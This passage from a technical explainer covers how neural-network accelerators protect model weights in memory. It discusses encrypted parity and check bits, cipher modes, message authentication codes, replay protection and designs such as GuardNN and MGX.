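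Some manufacturers sold WEP equipment with 104-bit keys instead of the standard 40-bit ones. The longer keys made no difference to the attack, which never uses the key.

Tampering could also break secrecy. An attacker could change the destination address in an encrypted packet to that of a machine they controlled. The wireless access point would then decrypt the packet and forward it there.

A second weakness has a closer parallel in weight memory. An attacker who knows one complete message can XOR it with its ciphertext to recover the keystream. Because WEP receivers accepted repeated initialization vectors, the attacker could keep using that keystream to encrypt new messages with correct checksums. Borisov and colleagues note that replacing CRC-32 with any other unkeyed function would not stop this, and that the system needs a MAC.

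Model weights in memory are even more exposed. Under CTR, the chip uses the same keystream every time it reads an address, until the owner writes new data there. An attacker who knows the weights stored at the address can work out the keystream and replace those weights with any others, complete with valid check bits. This works even if the check bits are a SHA-256 hash encrypted along with the weights.

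### Learning weights from failed checks

Check bits that are encrypted along with the weights can also reveal secret weights if an attacker can see whether the check passes. Borisov and colleagues demonstrated this kind of attack on the checksum of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. The checksum adds up the message as 16-bit numbers, and the receiver sends an acknowledgement only if the total is correct. They flipped two bits in the same position of neighbouring numbers. The total stayed correct only if one bit had been 0 and the other 1, so each acknowledgement told them whether the two secret bits differed.

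The same trick would work against a chip that decrypts weights under CTR and checks their sum. Suppose an attacker flips the bit worth 4 in each of two weights. If the bits differed, one weight rises by 4 and the other falls by 4, so the sum does not change. If they were the same, the sum changes by 8 and the chip raises an alarm. If the chip keeps running after each alarm, the attacker can repeat this for other pairs and learn most of the model.

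Linear codes do not have this leak. Under CTR, whether the test passes depends only on the attacker's pattern *e*, so the attacker learns nothing about the weights from the result.

### Public codes and strong ciphers

The calculation for a single AES block is a special case of a general theorem. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Encode-then-encipher encryption* (2000), considered a cipher that scrambles a message of any length as one unit. The sender first adds redundancy by a public rule and then applies the cipher. The redundancy can be a checksum, a row of zeros or structure the data already have.

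Bellare and Rogaway measure redundancy by density. An encoding is δ-dense if at most a fraction δ of all strings of any given length are valid. For example, adding 32 zero bits at the front gives δ = 2^−32. They prove that an attacker who has seen valid ciphertexts can forge a new one with probability at most 2δ, plus a term for how far the cipher falls short of a random permutation. The exact count for one block gives slightly less than δ, so the factor of 2 is slack in the bound.

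One of their examples is very close to parity-protected weights. ASCII uses seven bits per character, and some old systems set the eighth bit to make the number of ones odd. A random 50-byte string satisfies this rule with probability 2^−50. If a strong cipher scrambles all 50 bytes at once, the parity bits provide about the same protection as a 50-bit tag.

The theorem requires a *strong* pseudorandom permutation, which must look random even to someone who can request decryptions as well as encryptions. An attacker who alters memory is choosing inputs for decryption. A cipher could look random to anyone who sees only encryptions but always decrypt the all-zero ciphertext to some valid message that depends on the key. An attacker could then write zeros to memory and pass the check every time. Cryptographers believe AES is strong in this sense.

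CTR does not meet the requirement when applied to a whole message, because flipping one ciphertext bit flips one predictable plaintext bit. XTS meets it for each 16-byte block but not for a larger region.

#### Why secrecy is not enough

An and Bellare (2001), in *Does Encryption with Redundancy Provide Authenticity?*, proved that no public check, encrypted with the data, provides integrity with every secure encryption scheme. This holds even for schemes that keep data secret from an attacker who can obtain decryptions of other ciphertexts.

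A contrived scheme shows why. It adds one rule to the decryption step of any secure encryption scheme: if the ciphertext starts with a 1, the rest is the plaintext. The owner's ciphertexts always start with a 0, so their contents stay secret. But an attacker can write a 1 followed by any weights and the matching check bits, and the chip will accept them, so the scheme provides no integrity.

Public check bits work inside a strong block cipher because any altered ciphertext decrypts to a random plaintext. Secrecy alone does not guarantee this, so there is no contradiction with Bellare and Rogaway's theorem.

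CBC fails too, so the problem is not limited to contrived schemes. The US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) once proposed XORing all the plaintext blocks together and encrypting the result as a final block under CBC. An and Bellare cite earlier work that found this insecure. CBC decryption computes each plaintext block as D(Cₙ) ⊕ Cₙ₋₁, so the check depends only on the XOR of all the D(Cₙ) terms and all the ciphertext blocks. An attacker can reorder the ciphertext blocks before the final one without changing that XOR. Swapping two blocks that aren't neighbours garbles up to four blocks of weights, and the check still passes.

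A better checksum prevents the swap but not every attack. An and Bellare describe an attack by David Wagner that defeats every public check under CBC. The attacker asks the owner to encrypt, as one message, some data followed by the correct check bits for those data. The owner appends a second set of check bits before encrypting. The attacker then removes the part of the ciphertext that holds the second set, which leaves a valid ciphertext for a shorter message.

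Wagner's attack is unlikely to matter for a fixed model. The attacker would have to persuade the owner to encrypt chosen data, and a chip that checks the length of its model would reject the shortened version. The attack would matter more for a cloud service that encrypts customers' models under a shared key and accepts models of any length.

An and Bellare repaired CBC by encrypting the last block under a separate key, so that a block from the middle of a message can't serve as its last block. With this change, a public check can provide integrity, but only if it uses a much stronger function than a CRC. They suggest HMAC, a MAC built from a hash function, with a key that anyone may know. If the check's key is secret, a simpler and faster function is enough.

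### Where a MAC belongs

A MAC's tag does not need encryption to protect it, and placing it inside the encryption can create problems.

Around 2000, three widely used internet protocols combined encryption with a MAC in different ways. SSL, which protected web traffic, computed the tag from the plaintext and encrypted both. IPsec, which protects traffic between networks, encrypted first and computed the tag from the ciphertext. SSH, used for remote logins, computed the tag from the plaintext and sent it unencrypted beside the ciphertext.

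*The Order of Encryption and Authentication for Protecting Communications* (Krawczyk, 2001) found that only the IPsec order, which encrypts first and then computes the MAC over the ciphertext, is safe with every secure cipher and every secure MAC. Krawczyk built a counterexample for the other two orders from a cipher with perfect secrecy. The cipher replaces each 0 with 00 and each 1 with either 01 or 10, then encrypts the result with a random keystream. An attacker can learn a secret bit by flipping both ciphertext bits of its pair and seeing whether the receiver accepts the message. If the bit was 1, the flip swaps 01 and 10, which both decode to 1, so the MAC is still correct and the receiver accepts. If the bit was 0, the pair becomes 11, which is invalid, and the receiver rejects the message. The attack works even though the cipher and the MAC are each secure on their own.

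If the weights are encrypted first and the tag is computed from the ciphertext, the chip can reject any altered ciphertext before decrypting it, so its reaction cannot depend on the plaintext. The chip can also compute the tag and decrypt the weights at the same time. With the tag inside the encryption, it has to decrypt at least part of the data before it can start the check.

Krawczyk also proved that the SSL order is safe with CBC or with a keystream cipher, as long as the MAC is strong. A chip that uses CTR with a strong MAC inside the encryption is therefore not broken. He warns, however, that a harmless-looking change to the encryption can make this order insecure. Under CBC, for instance, encrypting the message and the tag separately is insecure, even though encrypting them together is secure.

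Bellare and Chanathip Namprempre compared the same three orders in 2000, and many engineers concluded from their paper that encrypting first is the only good choice. Rogaway, Shrimpton and Namprempre (2013) summarise this conclusion in *Reconsidering Generic Composition* and then question it. Encrypting first is still a sound default for weight memory because it relies on the fewest assumptions about the cipher.

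Besides the ciphertext, the tag has to cover the address and everything else that affects decryption, including the initialization vector or counter.

### Wider cipher blocks

The miss probability depends on the number of check bits and hardly at all on the size of the cipher block, so a larger block gives the same protection while using a smaller share of memory. With AES, a miss probability of 2^−64 requires 64 check bits in every 128-bit block, or half the memory. If the cipher encrypted 4,096 bytes as one block, the same 64 check bits would take up only 0.2%.

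A wide block also stops attackers from mixing old and new data within a region. Suppose a chip encrypts 4,096-byte regions with XTS and protects each region with one CRC-32, which is computed before encryption and encrypted with the data. The owner updates the model, and an attacker who knows both versions has recorded the old ciphertext. Restoring any one old 16-byte block changes the CRC by a known 32-bit pattern. Among any 33 of these patterns, some group XORs to zero. The attacker restores the old blocks in that group, and the region passes the CRC check with a mixture of old and new weights. With a single wide block, any mixture would decrypt to random data, and the attacker could only restore the whole region.

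A wide block also makes rejected data less dangerous. If a chip starts computing on such data before the check finishes, it uses random weights rather than weights an attacker chose.

With wide-block encryption, however, every plaintext bit depends on every ciphertext bit, so the chip must read and store all 4,096 bytes before it can use the first weight. Many wide-block designs also process the data more than once, typically with a fast hash before and after a layer of encryption. One flipped bit in memory corrupts all 4,096 bytes instead of 16. Neural network accelerators usually read weights in long runs, so wide blocks suit them better than they suit general-purpose processors, but the extra delay and on-chip memory are still significant.

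The basic modes in NIST's older recommendations do not include a wide-block mode. In 2024, NIST began gathering requirements for one, which it called an "accordion" because such a cipher can stretch to fit inputs of different lengths. In 2025, it announced plans to develop three accordions from variants of HCTR2, an existing design for encrypting stored data. None was yet a finished standard that a manufacturer could cite when seeking security certification.

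### Using an inner and an outer code together

Under a spreading mode, an inner code can detect a flipped bit but can't correct it, because decryption leaves about half the bits in the block wrong, far more than any practical error-correcting code can handle. The correction has to take place on the ciphertext, where the error is still a single bit.

A system that faces both memory faults and attackers needs two layers of check bits. The owner adds parity or other check bits to the weights, encrypts both, and then adds ECC bits computed from the ciphertext. When the chip reads the weights, it uses the ECC bits to correct small errors, decrypts the result, and tests the decrypted check bits.

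The inner check also detects changes that the outer check miscorrects or misses. If a SECDED decoder treats a triple flip as a single one and flips the wrong bit, the chip decrypts the result to a random block, which sixteen inner parity bits reject 65,535 times out of 65,536. If an attacker writes new ciphertext with matching ECC bits, the outer check passes, but the inner one detects the change at the same rate.

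A MAC can replace the inner check bits, and the ECC should then cover the ciphertext and the tag. The chip has to correct errors before it checks the tag, because a single flipped bit in the ciphertext or the tag makes the check fail, and a harmless memory fault would then look the same as an attack.

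## Can weights carry their own check bits without extra memory?

Check bits normally take up extra memory. Maji and colleagues give the example of a 64-bit cryptographic checksum for every 64 weights of 8 bits, which adds 12.5% to the size of the model. A single checksum for the whole model would add almost nothing, but the chip would have to fetch the whole model again after any mismatch. The owner can avoid this trade-off by overwriting the lowest bits of the weights with check bits, because those bits have little influence on the network's output.

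### Parity in the lowest bit

Burel, Evans and Anghel (2021), in *Zero-Overhead Protection for CNN Weights*, replace the least significant bit of each weight with a parity bit. They designed the method for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which mostly process images. The owner keeps the upper seven bits of an 8-bit weight and sets the last bit so that the byte has an even number of ones. The upper seven bits of 4 (00000100) contain a single one, so the last bit becomes 1 and the weight becomes 5. A weight of 5 (00000101) stays the same. The chip calculates with these slightly changed weights, and the model needs no extra memory.

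No 8-bit weight changes by more than one step, and about half don't change at all. Maji and colleagues call the accuracy loss in their thumbprint network almost negligible, and cite Burel and colleagues' analysis for the same conclusion.

The method loses slightly more precision than the one bit it uses. Rounding a weight to 8 bits leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.29 steps, and replacing the last bit with a parity bit raises this to 0.76. Plain 7-bit rounding would give 0.58 of the same steps. Parity does worse because the chip treats the parity bit as part of the number, although its value is unrelated to the weight's original last bit. The error would fall to 0.58 if the owner first rounded each weight to the nearest even number and the chip cleared the parity bit after checking it.

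The precision a weight loses by giving up a bit depends on its format. In a BF16 weight, the lowest fraction bit changes the value by at most 0.8%. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and giving up a bit leaves eight. The owner of a 4-bit model could use one parity bit for every two weights, so that only half of them lose precision.

On their own, these bits offer no more protection than ordinary parity. Maji and colleagues kept the simple parity rule and encrypted the result. *SANAI* (2026) and SILK also embed checks in the weights, but in other ways.

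### Grouping bits by position

Maji and colleagues' accelerator uses CRAFT, a tweakable block cipher. Besides the key and the data, CRAFT takes a third input, the tweak, which changes the ciphertext but doesn't have to be secret. The accelerator uses the memory address as the tweak, so the same weights produce unrelated ciphertext at different addresses. Maji and colleagues chose CRAFT over AES in XTS mode because its circuit is smaller and it makes faults inside the cipher easy to detect.

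The chip checks the weights in groups of 64. Each weight is 8 bits, so a group is 512 bits, or 64 bytes. The paper gives the group size as "0.5kB", which would normally mean 512 bytes, but its figure of 12.5% overhead for a 64-bit checksum is correct only for 512 bits.

The obvious layout, with eight whole weights in each 64-bit cipher block, would give far too little protection for a chip that can respond to an error by fetching the data again. By the 2^−*r* rule for *r* encrypted check bits, an altered block would pass all eight parity tests about once in 256 attempts.

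Maji and colleagues instead spread every weight across all eight cipher blocks of its group. The weights are unsigned integers, so the top bit is worth 128.

| Cipher block | Contents before encryption |
|---|---|
| 1 | the bit worth 128 from each of the 64 weights |
| 2 | the bit worth 64 from each weight |
| 3 | the bit worth 32 from each weight |
| 4 | the bit worth 16 from each weight |
| 5 | the bit worth 8 from each weight |
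| 6 | the bit worth 4 from each weight |
| 7 | the bit worth 2 from each weight |
| 8 | the parity bit of each weight |

To assemble a weight, the chip decrypts all eight blocks and takes one bit from each. An altered block can therefore change any of the 64 weights, and the chip accepts the group only if all 64 have even parity. Maji and colleagues treat each parity test as a coin toss and conclude that an altered group passes with probability 2^−64. An attacker who made a million attempts per second would need more than 500,000 years on average to succeed.

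This layout uses the same cipher and the same number of parity bits as the obvious one. It improves detection only by testing one altered cipher block against 64 parity bits instead of eight. With AES, the same arrangement would group 128 weights and miss an alteration with a probability of about 2^−128, compared with 2^−16 for sixteen whole weights in a block. However, the chip cannot use any weight until it has decrypted the whole group. The delay is small for 64 bytes, about as much as a processor usually reads from memory at once.

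### Deriving the miss probability

The following derivation, which is not in the paper, gives a more exact figure than 2^−64. It assumes that CRAFT behaves like an independent random permutation at each address.

All 64 parity tests pass exactly when the XOR of the eight decrypted blocks is zero in every position. A toy version with three blocks and four weights shows what this means:

- top bits: 1010
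- middle bits: 0110
- parity bits: 1100

The XOR of the three rows is 0000, so all four weights pass. Suppose an attacker alters the ciphertext of the middle row, and the row now decrypts to 0011. The XOR becomes 0101, and the second and fourth weights fail. The row would have to decrypt to 0110 to pass, but only the original ciphertext does, because a block cipher never maps two ciphertexts to the same plaintext under the same key and tweak.

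The same argument applies to 64 weights. If an attacker alters one cipher block, at least one bit of its plaintext changes. The weight containing that bit then has exactly one wrong bit, so its parity test fails. The chip therefore detects any change to a single cipher block, no matter how many ciphertext bits the attacker flips.

If an attacker alters two blocks, the change passes only if both plaintexts change in exactly the same positions. The change in one block is some nonzero pattern, and the other block matches it with probability 1/(2^64 − 1). For *k* altered blocks, the miss probability is

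pₖ = (1 − pₖ₋₁) / (2^64 − 1), with p₁ = 0.

The last altered block has to cancel the combined change of all the others, which is possible only if that combined change isn't zero. With two or more altered blocks, the probability that the changes cancel is practically 2^−64.

For random changes, the layout therefore matches a wide-block cipher that encrypts all 512 bits at once, including 64 parity bits, but it needs only a small cipher. The two differ when an attacker has old ciphertext.

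### Moving and restoring blocks

The parity test can't detect reordering by itself, because XOR gives the same result in any order. If all eight blocks of a group used the same tweak, an attacker could swap the block of top bits with the block of parity bits. This would swap the highest and lowest bits of every weight, and every parity test would still pass.

Moving encrypted blocks gives an attacker no advantage over writing random data, because the address tweak makes a moved block decrypt to random bits, as it does under XTS. Moving one block into a group is therefore the same as altering one block, which the chip detects unless the random bits equal the original plaintext, with probability 2^−64. Moving a whole group to another address changes all eight blocks and passes the check with probability 2^−64.

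An attacker can still replay old weights, because the tweak contains the address but no version number. After the weights are updated under the same key, the old ciphertext of a whole group still decrypts to the old weights with correct parity.

An attacker can sometimes restore only part of a group. For example, an update might change a single weight in a group from 129 (10000001) to 113 (01110001). Four of the eight cipher blocks differ between the two versions, and the attacker can see which ones by comparing the ciphertext. Restoring the old blocks for the bits worth 128 and 64 turns the weight into 177 (10110001). This flips two bits of the updated weight, so the parity stays even and the chip accepts a weight that was in neither version. A wide-block cipher would prevent such mixtures but not the replay of a complete group. Using a new key for each update, or adding a version number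 to the tweak, would stop both, provided the attacker can't also reset the version number the chip uses.

Replayed weights pose little risk to a smart card whose model never changes, but replayed inputs pose more. The chip checks the thumbprint features that arrive from the card reader with the same parity and encryption as the weights, and these features differ from one use to the next. If the reader encrypts them under the same key and tweaks each time, an attacker who has recorded a legitimate user's encrypted features can send them again later, and they will pass the check. Making each transmission unique, for example with a random number chosen by the card, would prevent this, but Maji and colleagues do not describe such a measure.

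### The chip and its tests

Maji and colleagues built the accelerator in a 28 nm process, with 16 processing elements that carry out the multiplications, and tested it with electromagnetic pulses. They first searched the chip's entire surface for its most vulnerable position with the protections switched off, then switched them on and attacked again. They concentrated on the model's biases, which are constants added to each neuron's total, because errors there reduce accuracy the most.

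They made 100,000 attempts in each of three classes, covering faults in the model, the input and the computation. The chip detected all of them.

Parity in the weights can't detect faults in the computation, so the chip uses its cipher, CRAFT, as a sensor for those. CRAFT keeps running while the network computes, and a small circuit tracks the parity of each 4-bit piece of its internal state. A pulse strong enough to disturb the multipliers will probably disturb the cipher too, and the resulting parity mismatch raises an alarm. In one test on the unprotected chip, an error in one neuron spread to the next and led to a wrong decision. The protected chip raised an error flag and did not run the next neuron. This sensor works against pulses that cover a large part of the chip. An attacker who opened the package and aimed a laser at a single multiplier might miss the cipher, and lasers are outside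 the paper's threat model.

A run of 100,000 attempts without a miss shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate for that kind of attack is below about 3 in 100,000. A higher rate would produce at least one miss in more than 95% of such runs. The result rules out a miss rate of 1 in 256, which would have let about 390 faults through. It cannot distinguish 2^−64 from 2^−16, because at 2^−16 the expected number of misses is only 1.5, and about one run in five would have none.

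For altered weights, the calculation, combined with confidence in CRAFT, is therefore stronger evidence than the experiment. There is no such calculation for faults in the computation, so the main evidence is the experiment, which applies to the pulses and positions that Maji and colleagues tried.

The protections increase the chip's area by 5.9%. At 0.60 volts and 25 MHz, they raise the energy for each multiplication and addition from 1.37 to 1.88 picojoules, or 37%. That is substantial for a battery-powered device, although the percentage increase is smaller when the energy for reading DRAM is included. Much of the increase may come from running the cipher throughout the computation. If so, a designer who needed only the memory check could avoid part of it.

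The journal version, *An Energy-efficient Neural Network Accelerator With Improved Resilience Against Fault Attacks* (Maji, Lee and colleagues, March 2024), adds clock glitching, in which an attacker briefly disturbs the chip's timing signal. It reports the same 5.9% increase in area. Maji's doctoral thesis, *Energy-Efficient Security Solutions for Next-Generation Embedded Systems* (2023), covers this chip and another accelerator that resists side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's power consumption. A smart card needs both kinds of protection, because an attacker who extracts the CRAFT key can encrypt any weights with correct parity.

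### Patterns that are already there

Overwriting the lowest bits creates redundancy but reduces precision. Researchers at Intel have looked for existing redundancy in data instead. In *Implicit Data Integrity*, Kounavis, Durham and colleagues (2018) observe that ordinary data contain far more repeated values than random data. A processor encrypts each cache line, the 64 bytes that it normally reads from memory at once, with a wide-block cipher. If anyone alters the ciphertext, the line decrypts to random bits and its patterns disappear. *Cryptographic Constructions Supporting Implicit Data Integrity* (Kounavis, Durham and Deutsch, 2018) presents encryption schemes designed for this purpose.

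One simple pattern is four equal 16-bit words among the 32 in a line. About one in eight billion random lines contains it. The full detector runs eight such tests, including ones for equal bytes, runs of the same byte, common values such as zero, and frequently repeated half-bytes. It accepts the line if any test finds its pattern. The researchers set the thresholds so that a random line passes with probability 2^−31, or about one in two billion. They consider this enough because they assume that a single failed attempt exposes the attacker and that the system can then change the key.

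The detector found patterns in 91% of 111 million cache lines from desktop programs and 84% of 1.47 billion from servers. The remaining lines need a stored MAC. If the processor finds no pattern, it looks for a MAC and treats the line as corrupt if there is none. Together, the eight tests take four clock cycles at 1.67 GHz and use about 117,000 logic cells. Parity for a group of 64 weights needs only 448 XOR gates. Neither count includes the cipher.

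Implicit integrity handles replay about as well as encrypted parity does. Kounavis proves in *Mitigating Both Data Corruption and Content Replay Attacks with Implicit Data Integrity* that ciphertext copied from one key's domain into another's is unlikely to show patterns after decryption. The proof does not cover old data restored under the same key, which still show their patterns after decryption.

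#### Do weights have enough patterns?

The desktop programs in Intel's measurements include office software, games and video players, but no neural networks. The number format of weights still gives a good idea of how they would fare.

BF16 weights would pass easily. One of the eight tests counts how often the two most common values occur in the upper four bits of each byte in the line. A BF16 weight with a magnitude between 2^−31 and 2, which covers nearly all trained weights, begins with 0011 if it is positive and 1011 if it is negative. A line holds 32 such weights, so at least half of its 64 bytes begin with one of these two values. In random data, some pair of values is this common in only about one in 20 billion lines.

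A test designed for BF16 weights could be much stricter. If the chip required all 32 weights to begin with one of these two values, a random line would pass with probability 2^−96. Even under XTS, which randomises only eight weights at a time, the probability would be 2^−24. The owner would have to replace exact zeros with tiny values, but the model would lose practically no accuracy.

With 8-bit integers, the result depends on the scale the developer chose. Suppose the weights follow a bell curve around zero, and the largest, at four standard deviations, becomes 127. The two most common values of the upper four bits then cover the integers from −16 to 15. About 25 of the 64 weights in a line fall in this range, but the test needs about 31, so fewer than one line in ten would pass. The other seven tests would hardly ever help. If one extreme weight lies at eight standard deviations, the others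 map to integers closer to zero and nearly every line passes. The better the scale fits the weights, the harder it is for Intel's detector to tell their bytes from random data. With a well-fitted scale, a system would need stored MACs for most of the model, which take up the extra memory this method is meant to avoid.

Well-scaled weights are still easy to distinguish from random bytes with a different test, because they are much smaller on average. The chip could add up the squares of the 64 weights in a line and reject the line if the total is too large. The owner knows the model and can set the limit so that every genuine line passes. If the weights in a layer of a million lines follow an ideal bell curve, with the largest at four standard deviations, a random line would pass at most about once in two billion times. Real weights often include more large values than a bell curve, which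 would force a higher limit and weaken the test. The test also depends on a wide-block cipher. Under XTS, where a block holds only sixteen 8-bit weights, roughly one random block in ten would pass.

Kounavis and colleagues also considered compressing each line and storing a MAC in the freed space, but found that only 78% of desktop lines could be compressed with reasonable overhead. This is much easier with weights because the space is always in the same place. The three highest exponent bits are the same in every BF16 weight of ordinary size, so an owner can replace these bits in each line with a 96-bit tag, and the chip can restore them after checking the tag. In a group of 64 eight-bit weights, the lowest bits could hold a 64-bit tag instead of 64 parity bits, with the same loss of precision.

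## What does a message authentication code add?

A MAC detects tampering under any encryption mode, including CTR, where encrypted parity bits fail. It can also detect replay, but only if its tag depends on a version number that the attacker cannot reset. Protecting these version numbers adds little overhead for model weights, though it adds a lot for ordinary memory.

### Computing and checking a tag

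*MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual construction for encrypted memory. The chip has one key for encryption and another for the MAC. It also needs a version number *v* for each address, which increases whenever the chip writes new data there. In the formulas below, ‖ denotes concatenation.

To write weights *P* to address *a*, the chip takes three steps:

1. It encrypts the weights in CTR mode, using the address and version number as the counter: *C* = *P* ⊕ E(*a* ‖ *v*).
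2. It computes the tag *T* = MAC(*C* ‖ *a* ‖ *v*).
3. It writes *C* and *T* to external memory.

To read the weights back, it does the following:

1. It fetches *C* and *T*.
2. It recomputes the tag from the fetched ciphertext, the address it asked for and the version number it expects.
3. If the result equals *T*, it uses the decrypted weights. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

The tag covers the ciphertext, so encryption comes before authentication, an order that Krawczyk found safe with every secure cipher and MAC. *SeDA* (2025), a later accelerator design, also computes its tags from the data, address and version number, each of which stops a different attack.

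| Input to the MAC | Attack that would succeed without it |
|---|---|
| Ciphertext | changing the stored weights |
| Address | moving a valid block and its tag to another address |
| Version number | restoring an older block and its tag at the same address |
| Secret key | computing a matching tag for any new ciphertext |

If the tag left out the address, a moved block would pass the check but decrypt to random weights, because the address is also part of the CTR counter. The attacker could not choose the new weights but could still ruin the model.

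### Guessing a tag

An attacker without the key can still guess the tag. A tag of *t* bits has 2^*t* possible values, so a single guess succeeds with probability 2^−*t*. An attacker who tries *q* different tags for one altered block succeeds with probability *q*/2^*t*. If the attacker also changes the data each time, the probability is 1 − (1 − 2^−*t*)^*q*, which is close to *q*/2^*t* when *q* is much smaller than 2^*t*.

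At a million guesses per second, guessing a 32-bit tag takes 36 minutes on average, and guessing a 64-bit tag takes about 290,000 years. A device with short tags therefore has to limit the number of failed checks. If a chip with 32-bit tags changes its key after 1,000 failures, the attacker's total chance of guessing a tag under each key is about 1 in 4.3 million. The device has to keep the count across restarts, or the attacker can reset it by switching the device off and on. Memory faults also count toward the limit unless ECC corrects them first.

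These figures assume an ideal MAC. GMAC, which MGX's designers considered for their accelerators, is somewhat weaker. It is the authentication part of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), a standard that combines CTR encryption with a MAC. According to Ericsson's *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025), the chance of forging a GCM tag depends on the length of the data and on earlier attempts. For 512 bytes of ciphertext and a 64-bit tag, the standard bound on that chance is about 2^−59, compared with 2^−64 for an ideal MAC.

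In GCM, one successful forgery can also reveal the internal key used for authentication, which lets the attacker forge as many tags as they like (Campagna, 2026, *GCM-SST*). This affects tags of every length but is most dangerous with short ones, because they are easier to guess.

In its *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (2026), NIST says it intends to remove support for tags shorter than 96 bits when it revises GCM. This would exclude the 64-bit tags in MGX. A 96-bit tag for every 512 bytes would take up 2.3% of the memory instead of 1.6%. The *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard*, which defines how programs use cryptographic devices, repeats a recommendation that CMAC tags be at least 64 bits.

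### Replay and the Merkle tree

The version number stops replay only if the attacker cannot restore the old number too. A general-purpose processor may write to any block at any time, so each block needs its own number. Intel's SGX, a technology for isolating sensitive programs, uses a 56-bit number for each 64-byte block, which increases memory use by 11%. Protecting 16 GB of memory therefore takes 1.75 GB of version numbers, far more than the chip can hold.

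The processor therefore stores the version numbers in external memory. An attacker can restore the old ciphertext, tag and version number together, and the three will still match.

The general remedy is a Merkle tree, in which each level authenticates the level below it and the top, called the root, stays on the chip. In the Intel design that Hua and colleagues used as their baseline, a 64-byte line holds eight version numbers and a 56-bit tag. The tag depends on the line's own version number, which is stored one level higher with those of seven other lines.

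Suppose an attacker restores an old block of weights, its tag and the line that holds the block's old version number. The chip checks that line using the line's own version number, which is stored one level up. That number rose when the owner updated the weights, so the line's old tag no longer matches. The attacker can restore the higher level as well, but its tag depends on a number another level up. The chip checks the top level against numbers in its own memory, which the attacker cannot restore.

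The tree needs more levels as the protected memory grows. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the MGX paper, gives four levels for 128 MB, five for 1 GB and six for 8 GB. A chip can avoid some of the extra reads by caching recently checked lines. This works well for programs that often return to the same data, but a neural network streams through its weights, so the cache usually evicts each line before it is needed again. In simulations for the 2022 paper, conventional protection increased memory traffic during inference by an average of 36%.

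### One version number for a whole model

Weights do not change during inference, so the chip writes them all once when it loads the model, then only reads them until the next update. All the weights can therefore share one version number, which fits in an on-chip register. They do not need separate numbers because their addresses already make the cipher and MAC inputs different.

Using one shared version number removes the need for a tree, since the attacker has no stored version numbers to restore. For an 8 GB model, the shared number takes eight bytes, while an SGX-style design would store 125 million version numbers, taking up 875 MB before counting the rest of the tree.

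Hua and colleagues require that each write to the same address use a different version number, and that a read use the number from the most recent write. Decryption fails if a read uses any other number. Reusing a number for writes to the same address makes replay possible and weakens the encryption. If two models are encrypted with the same keystream, XORing their ciphertexts gives the XOR of their weights. GCM also depends on not reusing numbers, and NIST (2023) stresses that its initialization vectors must not repeat for different messages.

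#### Restoring an old model

Suppose a door camera uses a face-recognition model that mistakes printed photographs for real faces, and the owner installs an update that fixes this. The update changes the weight at address 4096 from 5 to 9. An attacker has recorded the old ciphertext *C*₁ and tag *T*₁ for the whole model, and puts them back after the update.

| Version number used by the chip | Tag the chip computes at address 4096 | Result |
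|---|---|---|
| None | MAC(*C*₁ ‖ 4096), equal to *T*₁ | the chip uses the old weight, 5 |
| 1, read from external memory, where the attacker restored it | MAC(*C*₁ ‖ 4096 ‖ 1), equal to *T*₁ | the chip uses the old weight, 5 |
| 2, from an on-chip counter | MAC(*C*₁ ‖ 4096 ‖ 2), different from *T*₁ | the chip rejects the block |

With the on-chip counter, the attack succeeds only if the two tags happen to be equal, which has probability 2^−*t*. Restoring a single layer fails in the same way, because every block's tag has to match version 2. The version number has to be an input to the MAC as well as to the encryption. If the chip used it only for encryption, the old block would pass the check and decrypt to random weights.

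The counter protects the model only after the chip has loaded it. An attacker who controls the storage could give the chip an old but genuine model file at the next start. The chip would encrypt it under version 3 and treat it as the latest model. To prevent this, the device has to compare the file's release number with a minimum stored in permanent on-chip memory, or a remote user has to check which model the device loaded. A device that runs directly from encrypted flash also needs a counter that survives a loss of power.

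### GuardNN and MGX

Four researchers at Cornell University introduced this approach in two designs, which they first posted in 2020 and published in 2022. A separate group proposed TNPU, a similar design without a tree, at about the same time.

*GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes an accelerator that does not have to trust the computer controlling it. A remote user sends encrypted weights, and the accelerator decrypts them and re-encrypts them under its own memory key. At the start of each session, it generates a new memory key and resets its counters to zero. Without a new key, the repeated version numbers would produce the same keystream as before. Each command to load weights then raises the weight counter by one.

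The 128-bit input to AES consists of a 64-bit address and a 64-bit version number. Besides weights, the accelerator has to protect features, the intermediate results passed between layers. It writes features constantly, so their version number combines a count of inputs processed with a count of writes for the current input.

GuardNN reads features back using a version number from the controlling computer, which might be malicious. A wrong number cannot expose secrets because it affects only decryption. For weights, the accelerator uses only its own counter. To protect integrity, it also hashes its instructions and signs the result, so the user can check whether it ran the right sequence.

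In MGX, a trusted control processor on the chip runs the model's program and works out all the version numbers itself. It can keep one number for each layer's features and one for all the weights, so a network of 127 layers needs 128 eight-byte numbers, or 1 KB. The same method works for training, because each training step updates every weight once and raises their shared version number by one.

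#### Measured overheads

Hua and colleagues built a GuardNN prototype with encryption but no integrity check on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable logic. Encryption slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, mainly because the prototype's three AES circuits could not keep up with the memory. A fourth circuit would have reduced this to 1.9%.

The overheads of the integrity check come from simulations. The table gives averages for inference, with encryption included.

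| Design | Extra memory traffic | Extra traffic with a tree | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| MgX, first version (2020) | 0.8% | 29.0% | under 1% |
| GuardNN | 2.4% | 35.3% | about 5% |
| MGX, published version (2022) | 2.4% | about 36% | 3.2% |

The GuardNN paper reports its average slowdown as "1.05%", which is almost certainly a misprint for 1.05 times. Its comparison table gives 1.05 times for the image classifier VGG-16, and the text describes that result as 5%.

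The first MgX study simulated the circuit of CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator, with one tag per kilobyte. The 2022 study modelled two chips, one similar to Google's first TPU and one similar to a Samsung phone processor, with a 64-bit tag for every 512 bytes. The smaller units may explain part of the higher overhead in the 2022 study, but the accelerators and networks also differed.

Hua and colleagues also tested the two improvements in MGX separately. With on-chip version numbers but one tag for every 64 bytes, inference was 8% slower than without protection, and training was 12% slower. With each tag covering a larger unit but version numbers still in external memory, inference was 16% slower and training 20% slower. Removing version numbers from external memory therefore saved more time than reducing the number of tags.

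Larger units do not suit every model. DLRM, a recommendation model, looks up small entries scattered across large tables, so the researchers kept one tag per 64 bytes for those tables. With one tag per 512 bytes, the chip would have to read all 512 bytes to check a much smaller entry.

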